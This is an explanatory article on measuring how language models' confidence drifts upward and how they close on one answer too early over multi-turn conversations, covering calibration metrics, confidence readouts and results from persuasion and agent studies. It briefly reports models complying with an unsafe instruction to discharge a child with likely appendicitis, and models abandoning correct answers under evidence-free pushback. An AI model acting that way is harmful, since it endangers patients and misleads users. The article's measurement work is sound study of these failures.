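# Detecting gradual drift toward overconfidence and premature closure in conversations with language models

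## What counts as drift toward overconfidence or premature closure?

Each reply a language model gives depends on the whole conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. After enough exchanges, the model can become much more confident in an answer than what the user has told it warrants, or it can settle on one explanation while others remain open. Both faults are easy to miss because someone who checks the replies one at a time may find each of them reasonable.

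In an invented conversation of five turns, where a *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, the owner of a small bakery writes that she has been losing customers since spring. In March she raised her prices, a competitor opened two streets away at about the same time, and roadworks have taken the parking spaces outside her door. The model replies that any of these could be the main cause, and gives the price rise a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. She asks which to look at first, and the model picks prices, which it now calls the likely main cause. At the third turn she asks for more detail and gets a sensible paragraph about how regulars react when bread gets more expensive. At the fourth she asks what to do and gets a plan for winning back customers who care about price. At the fifth she asks for a summary for her business partner. The model writes that the March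 price rise drove the customers away, and doesn't mention the competitor or the roadworks. If she asked for a probability now, the model would give 0.95.

The user gave all the facts in her first message and only made requests in the other four. Yet none of the replies is bad as an answer to the message before it. She asked for one place to start, and a summary has to leave things out.

### Two faults, and how they come apart

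*Drift* is a change across turns that the information received in those turns does not justify. Here, the model's *confidence*, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it treats an answer as right, rose from 0.4 to 0.95 with no new evidence. *Premature closure* means settling on a conclusion while the available information still leaves reasonable alternatives open. The model did this separately when it dropped two explanations that nobody had ruled out.

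Overconfidence and premature closure can occur separately. In the story, the model would only be overconfident if, at the fifth turn, it still listed the competitor and the roadworks and suggested ways to check both, but gave the price rise a probability of 0.95. If it instead stayed at 0.4 and said so, but still built the whole plan around prices without asking about the parking, that would be premature closure alone. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this second pattern in clinical reasoning, where a model may express low confidence and still answer because its policy for deciding when to answer favours responding.

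*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) reports a similar case from tests of five models on medical questions. One request described a five-year-old with the classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 flagged the risk but still went along with the unsafe plan.

Premature closure can also occur without drift, because a model can settle on an answer at its first step. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking did this, diagnosing septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukaemia, and a blood count would have pointed to it.

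A model can settle too early even on a correct answer. In a guessing game from *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the hidden object is a television, and the first four clues are that it is human-made, typically found indoors, common in living rooms and larger than a book. A model that guesses "television" at this point is correct, but the clues do not yet identify the object, because an armchair fits them all too.

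The bakery could also be losing customers for several reasons at once, and the 0.4 was for the *main* cause. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients who have several conditions at once. In a controlled experiment with two equally severe conditions, GPT-5.6 identified the one whose findings came first in the consultation about twice as often as the other. Naming only one condition left the diagnosis incomplete, but a score that gives credit for any true condition would have hidden the omission.

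### Confidence and calibration

Whether 0.95 is too high depends on how often answers given at 0.95 turn out right. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives at 0.7, 70% should be correct. In symbols, for every value *c*,

P(answer is right | confidence = *c*) = *c*

A calibrated model still makes mistakes, but at the rate its confidence implies. The simplest measure of failure is the *signed gap*:

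signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy

A positive value is overconfidence, a negative one underconfidence. The measure that most papers report is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, took it from earlier work by Naeini and colleagues and used it as their main measure for neural networks. It sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin, and averages these with larger bins counting for more:

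ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin *k* and N the number of answers in all.

Suppose a model has ten conversations about questions with known answers. Early on it gives ten answers at 0.7, and seven are right, so the gap is zero. Later in the same conversations it gives ten answers at 0.9, and six are right. The signed gap is now 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30. Two thirds of that comes from the rise in confidence and one third from the fall in accuracy, which a plot of confidence alone would not have shown. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test.)

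Pooling all twenty answers gives an ECE of ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.30 = 0.15, which is half the ECE of the later answers. For this reason, Zhang, Li and colleagues compute ECE separately at each turn in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026).

ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Ten answers at 0.6 confidence with nine right would score 0.30 too, though that model is underconfident. The signed gap shows direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel. If those ten answers are combined with the ten at 0.9, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the signed gap is zero even though each bin is off by 0.30. A study of drift therefore needs both measures.

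Neither number can prove overconfidence or premature closure in a single conversation. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, and the bakery's prices may really have been the problem. Good calibration also doesn't rule out premature closure. A model that always answers at the first turn with 0.4 confidence, and is right 40% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but closes too soon every time.

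Hu and colleagues distinguish *confidence*, which belongs to one specific answer, from *uncertainty*, the spread of belief over all possible answers. Confidence in one answer doesn't show how belief is divided among the others. If confidence in prices is 0.4, the remaining 0.6 could be on one strong rival or spread over twenty weak ones, and those two situations call for different next questions.

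### The medical origin of the term

The term "premature closure" comes from research on doctors' mistakes. Later work usually cites *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which examined one hundred diagnostic errors involving specialists in internal medicine, using records and, where possible, interviews. The paper defined premature closure as the "failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after an initial diagnosis was reached" and found that it was the most common cause of the errors. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

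The term is older than that. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) asked physicians, residents and students to write problem lists from three case abstracts, and often found the error. In *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986) audited patient records with a computer algorithm and judged the diagnostic conclusion unjustified in 24 of 35 cases. They noted that other physicians accepted such conclusions without question.

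The difference between these studies matters for language models. Graber and colleagues began with known errors, so their figures cannot show how often doctors closed early and happened to be right. The 1986 audit assessed whether the record supported the conclusion, which is closer to what the definition requires.

The case closest to the bakery is one that Newman-Toker (2013) analysed in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*. A 44-year-old man had masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. His doctors made this their provisional diagnosis and began treatment, both of which Newman-Toker considers reasonable. Over the following months, they stopped calling the diagnosis provisional in his charts and stopped thinking of it that way. He felt better on steroids, and the team probably read too much into this, because steroids relieve the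 symptoms of many conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them. Meanwhile, scans showed the masses growing. Four months after he first fell ill, a second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Newman-Toker proposed that doctors attach a level of certainty, perhaps a percentage, to every diagnosis and keep it up to date. Measuring a model's confidence at every turn is much the same idea.

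The term has a wider meaning when applied to language models. Handler and colleagues define it as inappropriate commitment under uncertainty, meaning that the model answers or gives guidance when the safer response would be to ask, abstain, refuse or escalate. That covers replies to a single message and compliance with unsafe instructions, where there may be no list of alternatives to keep open. The category is useful for safety testing, but it is broader than the fault in the bakery conversation, and a high rate of premature closure in this sense does not show that the problem built up over several turns.

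### When settling on an answer is right

Conversations are supposed to narrow down the possibilities. Blood tests, for example, should leave a doctor with fewer diagnoses to consider. Zhang and colleagues require confidence to rise in their guessing games because each clue adds information, so a model whose confidence stayed flat there would be at fault.

How far confidence should rise is, in principle, a matter of arithmetic. A new fact should shift belief toward the explanations that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. Say the bakery owner had added at the third turn that the roadworks finished in June and the customers did not return. If that is 60% likely when prices or the competitor are the main cause, and 10% likely when the roadworks are, the three weights become 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Rescaled to add up to one, they are 0.53,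 0.40 and 0.07. The model would then have good reason to drop the roadworks and to grow surer of prices, though nowhere near 0.95. A request for a summary is equally likely whatever the cause, so it should move nothing. (The man's improvement on steroids was close to this kind of non-evidence.)

An unprompted rise in confidence may not be a fault. People often become surer by thinking a problem through without new facts, and they are sometimes right to. Perhaps 0.4 was too cautious, and the paragraph about regulars and bread prices worked out something implicit in the first message. One conversation can't settle this, but many conversations with checkable answers can, because useful reflection should raise accuracy along with confidence. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) counts a change in confidence as drift only if the follow-up questions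 are neutral, the model's own replies are the main new content, and there is no matching change in accuracy.

Looking at how settled the model is doesn't help either. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measures how similar a model's internal states are when it repeats the same task, and reports that correct and confidently wrong behaviour can look equally stable.

Drift toward overconfidence or premature closure is easy to confuse with sycophancy and context drift. A sycophantic model moves toward what the user believes or wants to hear. This can cause drift toward overconfidence, but the bakery owner never offered an opinion for the model to yield to. Context drift, as *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term, is a gradual departure from the user's goals or instructions. The bakery model did not drift in this sense, because it followed its instructions to the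 end.

### What a measurement has to supply

Drift is a trend, so measuring it requires recording the model's confidence, or the set of answers it is still considering, at several points in the conversation. A final confidence of 0.95 reflects drift if the model started at 0.4, but not if it started at 0.95.

It also needs some estimate of what the evidence justified at each point. Without one, a test penalises models for learning from new evidence. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy, criticises an earlier test, SycEval, for counting any change of answer after a scripted rebuttal as sycophancy, whether or not the change was warranted. The estimate usually comes from known answers, but there are other sources. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), annotations mark the earliest turn at which the evidence is enough to pick the correct diagnosis out of ten. *BeliefShift* (Myakala,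 Agrawal and Manche, 2026), which studies changes in users' beliefs, gave annotators a log of the new facts in each session so that they could tell revision from drift.

Occasionally the situation limits how much confidence can be justified. Two opponents in a debate cannot both be likely to win, yet in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), models on average put their chance of winning at 73% at the start of the debate and 83% at the end.

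The last requirement is a comparison, because confidence scores vary even when nothing has happened to change them. Harshavardhan, who expected confidence to rise over a conversation, asked three models a question followed by four neutral requests for elaboration. He also put the same opening question to each model five times in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of 0.032 in the continuous conversations but moved by only 0.004 across the fresh repeats, so the fall looks like an effect of the conversation. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The continuous conversations covered only fifteen questions per model, which is thin evidence, but it is enough reason to test whether confidence rises in each model instead of assuming it does.

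## How is a model's confidence read and scored at each turn?

In the bakery conversation, the model itself wrote the probabilities 0.4 and 0.95. Asking for a probability is one kind of *confidence readout*, which is any method of getting a number for the model's confidence. Some readouts use what the model writes about itself, while others use its internal states or how predictable its wording is. A conversation can change one of these without changing the others, so the results of a drift study depend heavily on which readout is used.

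### Seven readouts

The easiest method is to ask the model for a percentage. In the guessing-game experiments, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask for a number from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain), and divide by 100. In a second version, the model reasons step by step before giving the number. This works on any model that produces text, including closed commercial ones, but the stated number can be fairly separate from the model's internal probabilities. Hefan Zhang, Bingquan Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions often gave scores bunched near the top of the scale, which leaves little room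 to separate easy questions from hard ones. Cues of attitude in the prompt, such as criticism or approval, are common in ordinary conversations, and they pushed the stated numbers up without bringing them closer to the internal probabilities.

The second readout uses those internal probabilities directly. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer would punish long answers, so researchers take a geometric mean, the *length-normalised token probability*:

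confidence = exp( (1/n) × Σⱼ log pⱼ )

Here pⱼ is the probability of the *j*th of the answer's n tokens, given everything before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √0.36 = 0.6. The method needs access to token probabilities, which open models provide and many commercial services do not. The score measures how predictable the wording was. If a fact has three common phrasings, the model splits its probability among them, and the score understates its confidence in the fact. In a long conversation the score tends to overstate confidence, because a phrase such as "the March price rise" is easy to predict once the model has used it several times.

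A third approach is to have the model answer the same question many times from the same history, with some randomness in its word choice, and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 samples match the answer, confidence is 0.7. This also works on closed models, but each reading takes 20 replies, and someone has to decide what counts as a match, such as whether "prices" is the same answer as "the March increase". For free-form answers, Hefan Zhang's team had a second model group the samples by meaning. Agreement measures how strongly the history determines the answer, not how well the evidence supports it. If the history already contains the answer, the samples may simply repeat it.

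*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to the word or letter for "true" when judging a finished answer. The prompt shows the question and the answer, offers "A. True" and "B. False", and allows only one letter in reply. This requires one short extra call and access to token probabilities. The result depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models identical exam answers, placed either in the model's own message or in the user's. P(True) was on average 0.16 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and stated percentages were 0.18 higher. They suggest presenting the answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which improved calibration. For detecting drift, using the same placement at every turn probably matters more, because changing it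 partway through would look like a change in confidence.

Caiqi Zhang's team proposed a variant, *P(Sufficient)*, in which the model is asked whether the information so far is enough to conclude that the answer is exactly the one it guessed. After four clues that fit both a television and an armchair, a model can correctly guess "television" and still answer no. Of all the readouts, this comes closest to measuring premature closure, but it differs from the probability of being right. If two candidates remain and nothing favours either, a guess has a 0.5 chance of being correct, while P(Sufficient) should be near zero. Zhang's team tests its calibration against accuracy, which is therefore a slightly wrong target.

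The sixth readout uses the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A small separate network can learn to turn these into a confidence score. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues use a two-layer network that takes the average of the hidden states from the model's last layer. Training it requires access to the model's weights and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. The network learns which patterns in the hidden states accompanied correct answers in its training data, and those patterns may not predict correctness in a new kind of conversation.

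Finally, one can score the model's hedging words. This is easiest when the model picks from a fixed list. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven labels from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so that "somewhat high" counts as 0.67. Free text is harder to score because someone must decide what numbers to give "could be", "likely" and a flat assertion. But scoring it needs no extra question and works on old transcripts from any model. In the bakery conversation, it would have detected the shift from "any of these could be the main cause" to "the likely main cause" to a plain statement that the price rise drove customers away. However, it measures tone, which can change even when confidence doesn't. The summary for the business partner lost its hedges partly because summaries usually do.

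### Asking in a copy of the conversation

If a researcher asks about confidence within the conversation, the question and the reply become part of the history, and every later reply depends on them. A model that has written "80%" may stick to it. The question can also sound like a challenge. Zhaohan Zhang's team used "Are you certain about that?" as one of the messages to talk models out of their answers.

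To keep the confidence question from affecting later turns, a researcher can copy the conversation at the turn of interest, add the question to the copy, record the number and discard the copy. The researcher can also run several readouts at the same turn, each on a separate copy, so that they don't influence each other.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), for example, one model tries to persuade another. At each reading, the software adds a yes-or-no question to a copy of the listener's conversation and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The copies all begin with the same dialogue, so the server can store its work on that part and process only the new question. Even several readings per turn therefore take little extra computation.

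In the same study, about 83% of readings were close to one end of the scale, a firm yes or a firm no. Such a readout makes gradual change hard to detect because it jumps from one end to the other instead of moving steadily. P(True) and P(Sufficient) also have two options, so they could miss a slow rise for the same reason.

It is less clear how much asking for confidence within a conversation changes what follows. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a web-searching model report its confidence either alongside each action or in a separate call, and the two kinds of report predicted failure about equally well over the course of the task. This suggests that asking within the conversation doesn't make the reports less predictive, but it doesn't establish that the model would have acted the same way without the question. Asking in a copy of the conversation avoids this uncertainty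 and adds little overhead.

### From readings to scores

Confidence readings taken over one conversation form a curve. To judge whether the curve is too high, researchers compare confidence with accuracy at each stage across many conversations with known answers.

Zhaohan Zhang's team apply the ordinary ECE formula to one turn at a time:

ECE@T = Σₖ (n_Tk / N_T) × |accuracy_Tk − mean confidence_Tk|

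N_T is the number of conversations that reach turn T, and n_Tk is the number of those in which the model's confidence at that turn falls into bin *k*. Their second measure, ECE@D, applies the original ECE formula to the pooled answers from all turns.

In the earlier example of ten conversations, pooling halved the error of the later answers. Pooling can also hide a change completely. Suppose a model gives equally many answers at each of two turns, all with 0.7 confidence, and 90% are right at the first turn and 50% at the second. ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.20, but 70% of the answers across both turns are right, so ECE@D is zero. However, Zhaohan Zhang's team prove that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated overall.

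Conversations differ in length, which makes "turn 4" an awkward unit. It may be the end of one conversation and the middle of another. Caiqi Zhang's team therefore give turn *i* of a conversation with L turns the *information level* i/L. The third turn of six and the fifth turn of ten both get 0.5. They sort all turns into B groups by information level and compute

InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ_b |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

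ECE groups answers by confidence, whereas InfoECE groups them by how far the conversation has progressed and averages the confidence within each group. Overconfidence and underconfidence in the same group therefore cancel out. For example, if a group contains a wrong answer at confidence 1.0 and a right one at 0.0, its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so InfoECE is zero. Ordinary ECE would put the two answers in separate bins and report 1.0, the largest possible error.

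InfoECE is the absolute value of the signed gap at each level. A readout that gave every answer at a given level the same number, right or wrong, could score perfectly as long as that number matched the average accuracy. The measure also depends on the conversation's final length, so it can't be computed while the conversation is still running.

Caiqi Zhang's team use *Kendall's τ* for the direction of the curve. It compares the confidence at every pair of turns in a conversation:

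τ = (pairs that rise − pairs that fall) / (L(L − 1)/2)

If confidence goes 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9 over four turns, there are six pairs of turns. Confidence rises in five and falls in one, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means that confidence rose at every turn. Ties count as neither rises nor falls.

τ rewards any rise, earned or not. Had the bakery model's confidence gone 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 while the owner supplied no new facts, it would score a perfect 1. So would a creep from 0.40 to 0.44 in steps of 0.01, since the size of the steps doesn't enter. And a model that rightly became less sure after bad news would lose marks. As a measure of quality, τ makes sense only where every turn is known to bring useful information.

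### Guessing games in which every clue should help

Caiqi Zhang's team built conversations to meet that condition. One model, the Hinter, is given a secret object or city and provides a helpful hint at each turn. A second model, the Guesser, makes a guess and indicates whether other answers would still fit. The game ends when the guess is right and the Guesser indicates that no other answer fits. The team collected games about 226 objects and 223 cities, with seven or eight turns each on average. They then kept the transcripts unchanged and gave them to four models, which guessed at every turn and rated their own guesses: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The team also tested the models on GRACE and TrickMe, two existing sets of quiz questions whose clues become more and more specific.

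Each cell shows InfoECE (lower is better), then τ (higher is better), for the two larger models on the guessing games.

| Readout | Llama 70B, objects | Llama 70B, cities | Qwen 72B, objects | Qwen 72B, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.60 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.53 |
| Stated after reasoning | 0.58 / 0.34 | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.51 / 0.72 | 0.65 / 0.79 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.57 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.29 | 0.69 / 0.13 |
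| P(True) | 0.68 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.03 | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.13 / 0.48 | 0.05 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.28 / 0.84 |

Most of these errors are very large. Llama 70B named the right city only 19% of the time, so an InfoECE of 0.80 for P(True) means its confidence was close to certain for nearly every guess. A model can also do well on one score and badly on the other. When Qwen 72B reasoned before stating a percentage, its confidence rose quite steadily with each clue (τ of 0.72 on objects) but was still off by half the scale.

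P(Sufficient) was the best calibrated method on the city game. On objects, it did no better than P(True) for Qwen 72B, and for the small Llama model, agreement among samples was far better calibrated, at 0.18 against 0.41 for P(Sufficient). The 0.05 on the city game may also be misleading. InfoECE averages within each level and most city guesses were wrong, so a method that gives low numbers to everything will look well calibrated. The score doesn't measure whether P(Sufficient) is higher for right guesses than for wrong ones.

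For Llama 70B on GRACE, the paper reports an InfoECE of 0.96 when the model states a percentage after reasoning, which seems too high. The model was right 48% of the time on that set, so even total certainty at every turn would produce an error of only about 0.52. In an appendix, the two Llama models' calibration scores are also nearly swapped compared with the main results. The table above uses the main results, which fit the confidence levels reported elsewhere in the paper.

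The scores above rate the model's current guess, which keeps changing, so the curve combines confidence in different answers. When the models rated the *correct* answer at every turn instead, confidence rose much more steadily. For P(Sufficient) with Llama 70B on objects, τ increased from 0.48 to 0.92. Outside a game, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, but we can often track a few named candidates. In the bakery conversation, that would mean asking about prices, the competitor and the roadworks at every turn.

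The games are limited in what they can show about drift because the team kept only those that ended in a solution. The data therefore contain no conversations in which the clues ran out or didn't help, when a model should *not* become surer. A readout that rose with the turn number alone would do well on τ here, which is why the same paper also tests turns with no useful content. The four models were also old, dating from 2024, more than a year before the paper appeared in January 2026.

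### What persuasion does to calibration

Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues asked a model a factual question, let it answer in a few words, and then sent a message picked at random from a set built on eight persuasive strategies. None of the messages offered any evidence. Some were mild ("That doesn't sound right to me"), one called the response stupid, and one proposed a different answer.

When Llama 3.1 8B's confidence was read from token probabilities, its ECE on TriviaQA's trivia questions rose from 6.4% at the first turn to 26.4% at the second. It also rose from 7.3% to 21.6% on science questions and from 24.1% to 35.0% on a set of real search queries. The models changed correct answers to wrong ones far more often than they corrected wrong ones, and their confidence did not fall to match. On average, the answer went from right to wrong in 23.7% of the conversations in which confidence rose.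 The team ran these tests with five random seeds and reported the best calibration, so typical runs may have been worse.

For the trivia questions, ECE@D was 9.4%, which would look like a mild problem on its own. Scores from later turns also need some caution, because each conversation stopped when the model changed its answer, or after five turns at most. ECE@3 therefore covers only conversations in which the model kept its answer at turn 2, which is a different set of questions from the one ECE@1 covers.

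Much of the miscalibration seems to come from the conversation history, which raises the probability of whatever answer comes next. In a separate comparison, the team took the answers from later turns and computed their token probability given only the original question. Llama's ECE was then 7.6% at the first turn and 8.1% at the second, and it stayed below 10% through the fifth. ECE also barely changed between the first two turns for Qwen2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. So without the history, the models' probabilities still matched their accuracy reasonably well. The team made this comparison as a baseline for their own method, but it may be the paper's most useful result for studying drift.

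Their method, MTCal, is the small network trained on hidden states. ECE itself can't serve as a training target, because sorting answers into bins breaks the smooth link between the network's output and the error that training relies on. So the team sorted the answers at each turn into bins by token probability, worked out the share of right answers in each bin, and trained the network to output that share:

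loss = average of (accuracy of the answer's bin at that turn − network's confidence)²

They trained the network on 800 questions from each dataset and tested it on 1,000 others. On TriviaQA with Llama, ECE was 5.0% at the first turn and 2.3% at the second. Across three models and three datasets, second-turn ECE never exceeded 9.2%. A network trained on trivia performed nearly as well on the other two datasets.

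These are good results on the same quantity that the training imitates. The *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is a tougher test because it also rewards a readout for separating right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. With Llama on trivia, token probability scored 0.222 over all turns and MTCal 0.200, a much smaller improvement than in ECE. On search queries the improvement was larger, from 0.313 to 0.228. The test conversations used the same kinds of persuasive message as the training conversations, so these results don't show how the network would behave when the user never objects, as in the bakery example.

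In the team's example of MTCal, a user asks a model to name the first monarch of the House of Lancaster. The model answers Henry IV, and MTCal gives this answer a confidence score of 0.65. The user objects twice without giving a reason, and the model repeats its answer each time. Oddly, the score rises to 0.69 and then 0.75. It drops to 0.44 when the model gives in and names Henry of Grosmont.

To an outside observer, an answer that survives two challenges is probably right more often than one that has faced none, so a network that is well calibrated at every turn should give it higher confidence. But the objections contain no information about medieval England, so the climb in confidence also seems to be drift. Calibration and freedom from drift are closely related, but a readout trained for one can break the rule for the other.

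### The same transcript through different readouts

The experiments so far mostly compare readouts by their scores. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked whether different readouts move in the same direction. He had Qwen2.5 7B answer 200 trivia questions, followed each answer with one of several controlled messages, and applied four readouts to the same transcripts: stated confidence, token probability, P(True), and a simple hidden-state classifier trained on first-turn answers and then left unchanged.

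The plainest message only asked the model to answer again, and not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. The message gave the model no new information, and accuracy barely changed. Stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, token probability rose by 0.14, the classifier's score rose by 0.15, and P(True) changed by less than 0.01. A researcher looking for drift in these conversations would therefore report a fall, a rise or no change, depending on which measure they used.

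The calibration scores split in a similar way when the user instead claimed the answer was wrong and offered a plausible but false alternative. Alongside ECE, Tran reports *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Readout | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
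|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Token probability | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state classifier | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Persuasion did not improve the model's stated confidence, even though ECE improved. Before persuasion, the model stated an average confidence of 0.28 and was right 59% of the time. Afterwards, it stated 0.10 and was right 44% of the time. The signed gap between confidence and accuracy went from −0.31 to −0.34, so the model remained badly underconfident.

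The hidden-state classifier has a different problem. Its score rose by about 0.32 on questions that the model got wrong both at first and when asked to repeat itself, even if the classifier had not seen those questions in training. Tran interprets the score as tracking the answer the model keeps, whether or not that answer is true. He found the same on Llama 3 8B but not reliably on the other models he tried. This probably explains part of MTCal's advantage, since its training includes later turns, while a classifier trained only on first answers has no examples of repeated wrong answers to learn from.

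P(True) does best in the table, but the result may not hold in other setups. Zhaohan Zhang's team tested the same model on the same dataset, with their own prompts and persuasive messages. Between the first and second turns, the ECE of P(True) rose from 31% to 38% and the ECE of stated confidence rose from 44% to 58%, whereas Tran found a fall. Token probability is the only measure for which both studies found that persuasion makes calibration worse. Some of the difference must come from the wording of the messages and the confidence question. Tran also labels this part of his work exploratory, and his registered prediction that persuasion would raise stated confidence was wrong.

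I would not trust a claim of drift that rests on a single readout.

 Two that move together on the same turns make a much better case.

### Newer models and agents

Companies rarely give outsiders access to token probabilities and hidden states, so most of these results come from small open models, and there is less evidence on newer closed ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but a single score per model can't show a trend across turns. The two lower scores are well below the second-turn errors of stated confidence in the persuasion experiments, though the tasks differ. In Harshavardhan's five-turn conversations, stated confidence changed very little but could still be too high. On technical questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated a confidence of about 0.95 at the fifth turn and was right about 80% of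 the time.

More recent work covers *agents*, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as web search. Each step corresponds to a turn. Li and colleagues tested five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions that take long searches to answer, and had them state a confidence at every step. The models were overconfident from early on but became somewhat less so. Halfway through, their average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end, the average had fallen to 65%. ECE was 0.46 halfway and 0.34 at the end. Both figures equal the signed gap, which happens only when no bin is underconfident on balance.

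The halfway figure should be read cautiously because it compares confidence at one step with success at the end of the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes between whether a single step is right and whether the run reaches its goal. In one of Li's examples, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador states 70%, 65%, 60% and 55% confidence while it tries several lines of search, then 85% when it opens the right man's page, and finally 95%. The early numbers seem to concern searches it soon abandoned. Such changes of direction were common and help explain why AUROC was no better than 0.60 halfway and reached 0.85 at the end. On command-line tasks, where early actions are harder to undo, stated confidence was more informative at the halfway point, with AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78.

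In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested three other kinds of readout on completed agent tasks, using five models and four datasets. Token probabilities, repeated runs and self-assessment each failed in some settings. Token probabilities were especially fragile because the score depends on how the values from all the turns are combined. For Qwen3.5 9B on telecom support tasks, averaging over the turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using the first turn alone gave 0.23, meaning failed runs mostly looked more confident than successful ones. Asking the model to assess the finished transcript took one extra call and was the best low-compute option in most settings. Repeating the whole task was often better still, but required three more runs.

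Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B for step-by-step confidence that matched the final outcome, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the gain came from recognising at the first step which tasks the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the *same* task remained much harder, and measuring drift within one conversation would require that ability.

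## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

The calibration scores described so far compare confidence with accuracy, so they need questions with known answers. Many questions that people discuss with a model at length have no known answer, such as why the bakery lost its customers. Some faults can still be detected from the confidence numbers alone. If a model's confidence in its first explanation rises so consistently across conversations that anyone could predict the rise, something is wrong with those numbers, even if nobody ever learns which explanations were true.

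### A rational change of mind has no predictable direction

Suppose the bakery owner expects that by next week she will, on balance, be surer that prices are to blame. Then she already has a reason to be surer today. Once she has taken that into account, her confidence may still rise or fall next week, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, must cancel out. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a *martingale*. If pₜ is her confidence in a fixed claim at turn *t*, then

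expected value of pₜ₊₁, given everything known at turn *t* = pₜ

Suppose two hypotheses, A and B, are equally likely, and a test points to the right one 80% of the time. If the test points to A, belief in A should rise to 0.8, and if it points to B, belief in A should fall to 0.2. Both results are equally likely beforehand, so belief in A averages ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.5 afterwards, the same as before. But confidence in *whichever hypothesis leads* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 whatever the test shows, and this rise is rational even though it is completely predictable.

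A test for drift therefore has to follow a fixed claim, such as "the price rise is the main cause", rather than the model's current best answer. The researcher also has to choose the claim without looking at how the conversation ends, for example by taking the explanation that leads at the first turn. Choosing the explanation that leads at the end would show a rise even for a perfect reasoner, because it leaves out the explanations that became less likely. Confidence in the *correct* hypothesis should rise too, to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average in this example, which is why tests based on guessing games could require a rise.

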